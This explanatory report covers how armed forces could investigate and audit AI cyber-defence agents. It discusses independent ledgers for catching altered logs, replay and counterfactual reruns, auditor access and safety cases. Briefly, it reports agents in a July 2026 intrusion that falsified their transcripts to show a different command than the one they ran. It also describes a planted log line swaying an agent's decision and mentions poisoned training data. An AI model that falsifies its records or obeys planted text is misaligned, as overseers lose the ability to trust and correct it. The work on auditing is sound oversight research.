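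Software can accidentally leave gaps in its logs. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, failed to record some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. When the model sent several calls at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents in the July 2026 intrusion had deliberately made their transcripts show a different command from the one they ran.

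Careful reading is a weak defence against altered records. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records and mixed the altered versions with the originals. One of the best AI readers flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the genuine ones, while a human panel flagged 37 percent and 10 percent, respectively.

The researchers got far better results by keeping a separate ledger of what passed between the harness and the model, then comparing it with the harness's log. They treated entries found only in the ledger as omissions from the log, and entries found only in the log as inventions. In a test whose rules they had fixed beforehand, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine records. The test used civilian coding tasks, and the alterations didn't come from an opponent trying to defeat the ledger. Still, the result is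 some of the strongest evidence available for any method in this section.

None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it, so a force would have to add one. For the 02:00 defender, the network switches could keep a second record, since every isolation has to pass through them. If the switches recorded 43 isolations in March and the defender recorded 41, the investigator would know to look for the two missing from the defender's record. Comparing the records fails if the same intruder, or the same contractor's faulty software, controls both.

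### Replaying the decision

Replay can mean playing back the model's stored outputs, which shows what the surrounding software did with them but doesn't test the model. It can also mean running the saved model again on the saved inputs, which tests whether the model makes the same decision.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that packages an agent's run so that it can be checked and replayed later. Replay supplied every model response from storage in all ten test scenarios, but only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to the end, because the system didn't also supply the tools' stored responses. The packages held about 65 percent of the kinds of evidence the scenarios called for. Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls the software experimental and acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false package.

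A rerun may not reproduce the original decision, even with the same model. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the investigator needs the settings that controlled the randomness as well as the prompt. Rounding can also change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds down each time and gets 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,001. Chips that divide a sum among many processors may add the parts in a different order on each run. The effect is usually tiny, but it can move a score from 0.8501 to 0.8499, which reverses the decision if the threshold is 0.85. Live tools are a bigger problem, because a search of the network three weeks later will return different results.

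The investigator should therefore rerun the unchanged case many times before changing anything. Suppose a language-model agent isolated the server and gave "abnormal outgoing traffic" as its reason. The log it read also contained a line, possibly planted by an intruder, stating that the server was compromised. The investigator runs each version 100 times, with these invented results:

- With the original inputs, the agent isolates the server 94 times.
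- With normal traffic and the suspicious line still present, it does so 91 times.
- With the abnormal traffic but without the line, it does so 12 times.

The difference between 94 and 91 could easily be chance, so the agent's stated reason had little effect on its own, but the line in the log had a large effect. This is a counterfactual test, which changes one proposed cause and leaves everything else the same.

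Such tests can miss a cause when another would have led to the same decision. If heavy traffic and a new destination are both present, and either is enough to trigger isolation, removing one changes nothing, and the investigator may wrongly dismiss both. Removing causes in pairs solves this but takes longer, since 20 possible causes form 190 pairs. Feature attribution or a sparse autoencoder could suggest which pairs to test first.

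Investigators also can't tell an agent's motive from a harmful action alone. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that researchers need a discipline of "model forensics", because closer investigation of alarming behaviour has mostly found harmless explanations. A force should be as cautious about concluding that its agent was malicious as about accepting the agent's excuse.

### Storage, slow links and secrets

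Storage is a manageable problem. If the defender makes 10,000 decisions a day and receives 1,000 four-byte numbers for each, its inputs take up 40 megabytes a day. The raw traffic is much larger. A network that carries one gigabit per second on average produces almost 11 terabytes a day. A force could delete most of this after a few days but automatically preserve the hour of traffic around each isolation, so that an investigator could check whether the defender's inputs matched the traffic.

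Saving a language model's activations would be wasteful, because investigators can recompute them from the transcript, provided they still have the model. At two bytes per activation, a model with 80 layers of 8,000 units would produce about 2.6 terabytes of activations over a transcript of two million tokens. The transcript takes about 8 megabytes.

Even 8 megabytes is a lot to send from a ship or a forward unit with a poor connection. At 10 kilobits per second, it would take almost two hours. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (2023), an overview of defensive agents for military systems, treats this "tactical edge" as vastly different from an office network. A unit there could store the full record locally and send only the hashes until it has a better connection.

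A hash is not enough for an offensive agent that erases itself, because investigators can't reconstruct the deleted data from it. Such an agent would have to send home a short list of its important actions. Two hundred actions at 100 bytes each would take 16 seconds to send at 10 kilobits per second, but any transmission could reveal the agent to the enemy. Its owner can at least keep a record of the agent's version, orders, limits and test results from before the launch. From that record alone, an investigator could establish what the agent had permission to do but not what it did.

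Classification makes it harder to decide who should see which records. LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025) raises the question of how a force can explain a system's reasoning, data and limits without exposing secrets to adversaries. Part of the answer is to let auditors check a record without reading all of it. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, the log's chain covers a hash of the sensitive content instead of the content itself, so the chain still verifies if the operator later erases the content. A force could use the same design to withhold an intelligence source from an auditor while proving that nobody had replaced the entry. But the auditor would have to take the withheld content on trust, so someone with a higher clearance should check a sample of it.

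Suppliers also have secrets, so an investigator may need a company's cooperation to rerun a model or examine its training. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the companies with deals with the US Department of Defense. A force has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, so that is the time to require the supplier to keep each version of the model and let cleared investigators use it.

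### How far inside an auditor can get

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than inputs and outputs. White-box access allows stronger attacks on a model, closer study of its internal computations, and retraining to bring out hidden abilities. The researchers also want auditors to see what surrounds the model, such as its data, documentation and internal test results. Applied to the 02:00 case, each kind of access adds something different:

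| Access | What the auditor could do | What would remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Rerun the decision and change its inputs | Which internal computations mattered, and whether a rare trigger exists |
| White-box | Trace the score through the network and search more efficiently for inputs that fool it | Why training produced this behaviour |
| Training data | Look for poisoned examples, or a lack of legitimate night-time transfers | What the developers knew about them |
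| Staff | Ask who had noticed earlier false alarms and why the threshold was 0.85 | Anything people have forgotten or want to hide |

Auditors can have white-box access to a model without receiving its weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that they could run their analyses through a controlled interface or at the developer's premises. Either arrangement would also suit a classified model.

On 28 July 2026, METR published proposals for investigating AI incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the proposals would let outside researchers run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, developers would also retrain models without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full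 investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests releasing basic facts sooner.

Reviewers' access varies widely. Wijk and colleagues could read transcripts and question staff at OpenAI. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. A review based only on such a report can find gaps in a company's argument but can't establish whether the underlying evidence is accurate.

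The timing of access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. It proposes that outside evaluators work inside companies with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it hopes to become such an evaluator, but the point about timing is sound. Anthropic has chosen Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture.

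All of this access is voluntary. Two experts at the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, propose a federal investigator with the power to compel documents and testimony, modelled on the US agency that investigates plane crashes. A military version would also need security clearances and would need to report to someone outside the command that ran the system.

### Testing defenders in Britain

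Records help after a decision, but the UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme also developed a process for judging beforehand whether a defender is fit to use. QinetiQ, the defence company that designed it, describes six phases, which involve repeatedly identifying the main risks, gathering evidence about them and updating the assessment.

QinetiQ demonstrated the process on defenders that three other companies had trained. It first tested them in PrimAITE, a simulator with attackers, defenders and ordinary users, and then moved the best one to PalisAIDE, a more realistic environment. Both environments represented a military communications network with two types of attacker. The main measure was how well the network's users achieved four mission objectives. CybORG has no comparable measure of whether the network serves its purpose.

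The evaluators compared the network's performance with and without attacks, and also checked whether the defender did harm when there was no attack. That last comparison can change the verdict. In an invented example, these are the percentages of movement orders that arrive on time:

| | No defender | With defender |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98 | 93 |
| Attack | 60 | 90 |

The defender saves 30 points on a day with an attack and loses 5 on a day without one. It improves the average only if attacks occur on more than one day in seven, since 30 × 1/7 equals 5 × 6/7. A commander might still want it on a network with fewer attacks, because an intruder can do other harm besides delaying orders, but should know about the loss on days without an attack.

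Moving to the more realistic environment revealed differences in how engineers had configured the two environments, and indicated that more varied training could make the defenders more robust. QinetiQ's public account gives no scores. It shows that the process can be carried out and find problems, but not that defenders that pass it perform well on a live network. QinetiQ was independent of the companies that trained the defenders, but it had built PrimAITE, so a different evaluator should check whether the simulator is realistic.

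QinetiQ says that armed forces still need a framework for accepting such systems into service. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), which the same programme supported, says evaluation must improve before deployment. Its experiments use abstract simulations.

### Safety cases

A safety case could supply part of that framework. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. A case for letting the defender work unattended at night might claim that it will never keep a vital server offline for more than 15 minutes, for these reasons:

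1. A written rule prevents the defender from isolating any server on a protected list. The evidence is the rule itself and a test on every listed server.
2. The list contains every vital server. The evidence is a monthly check by the staff who depend on them.
3. If the list misses one, separate software reconnects it after 15 minutes unless a person intervenes. The evidence is a series of timed drills.

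Laying out the argument makes it easier to challenge. The second step is probably the weakest, because a busy logistics unit may forget to register a new server. The third creates a security problem, since an intruder on an isolated server could wait 15 minutes for it to reconnect. The force might therefore require a person to decide whether to reconnect a server, and staff the night shift so that someone is available to do it.

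This case doesn't depend on understanding the defender's weights. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument a developer can make about an advanced AI system: that it can't cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The three steps above are an argument from control, which is the easiest kind to audit for a defender that can clearly do damage. An argument from trustworthiness would require much stronger evidence about how the model behaves on unfamiliar networks.

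Safety cases can also create false confidence. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the case was full of errors and had become a paperwork exercise, partly because the people preparing it already assumed the aircraft was safe. A force could reduce this risk by paying a separate team to look for flaws in the argument, and by suspending the defender's authority whenever a retrained model or new logistics software invalidates a step in that argument.
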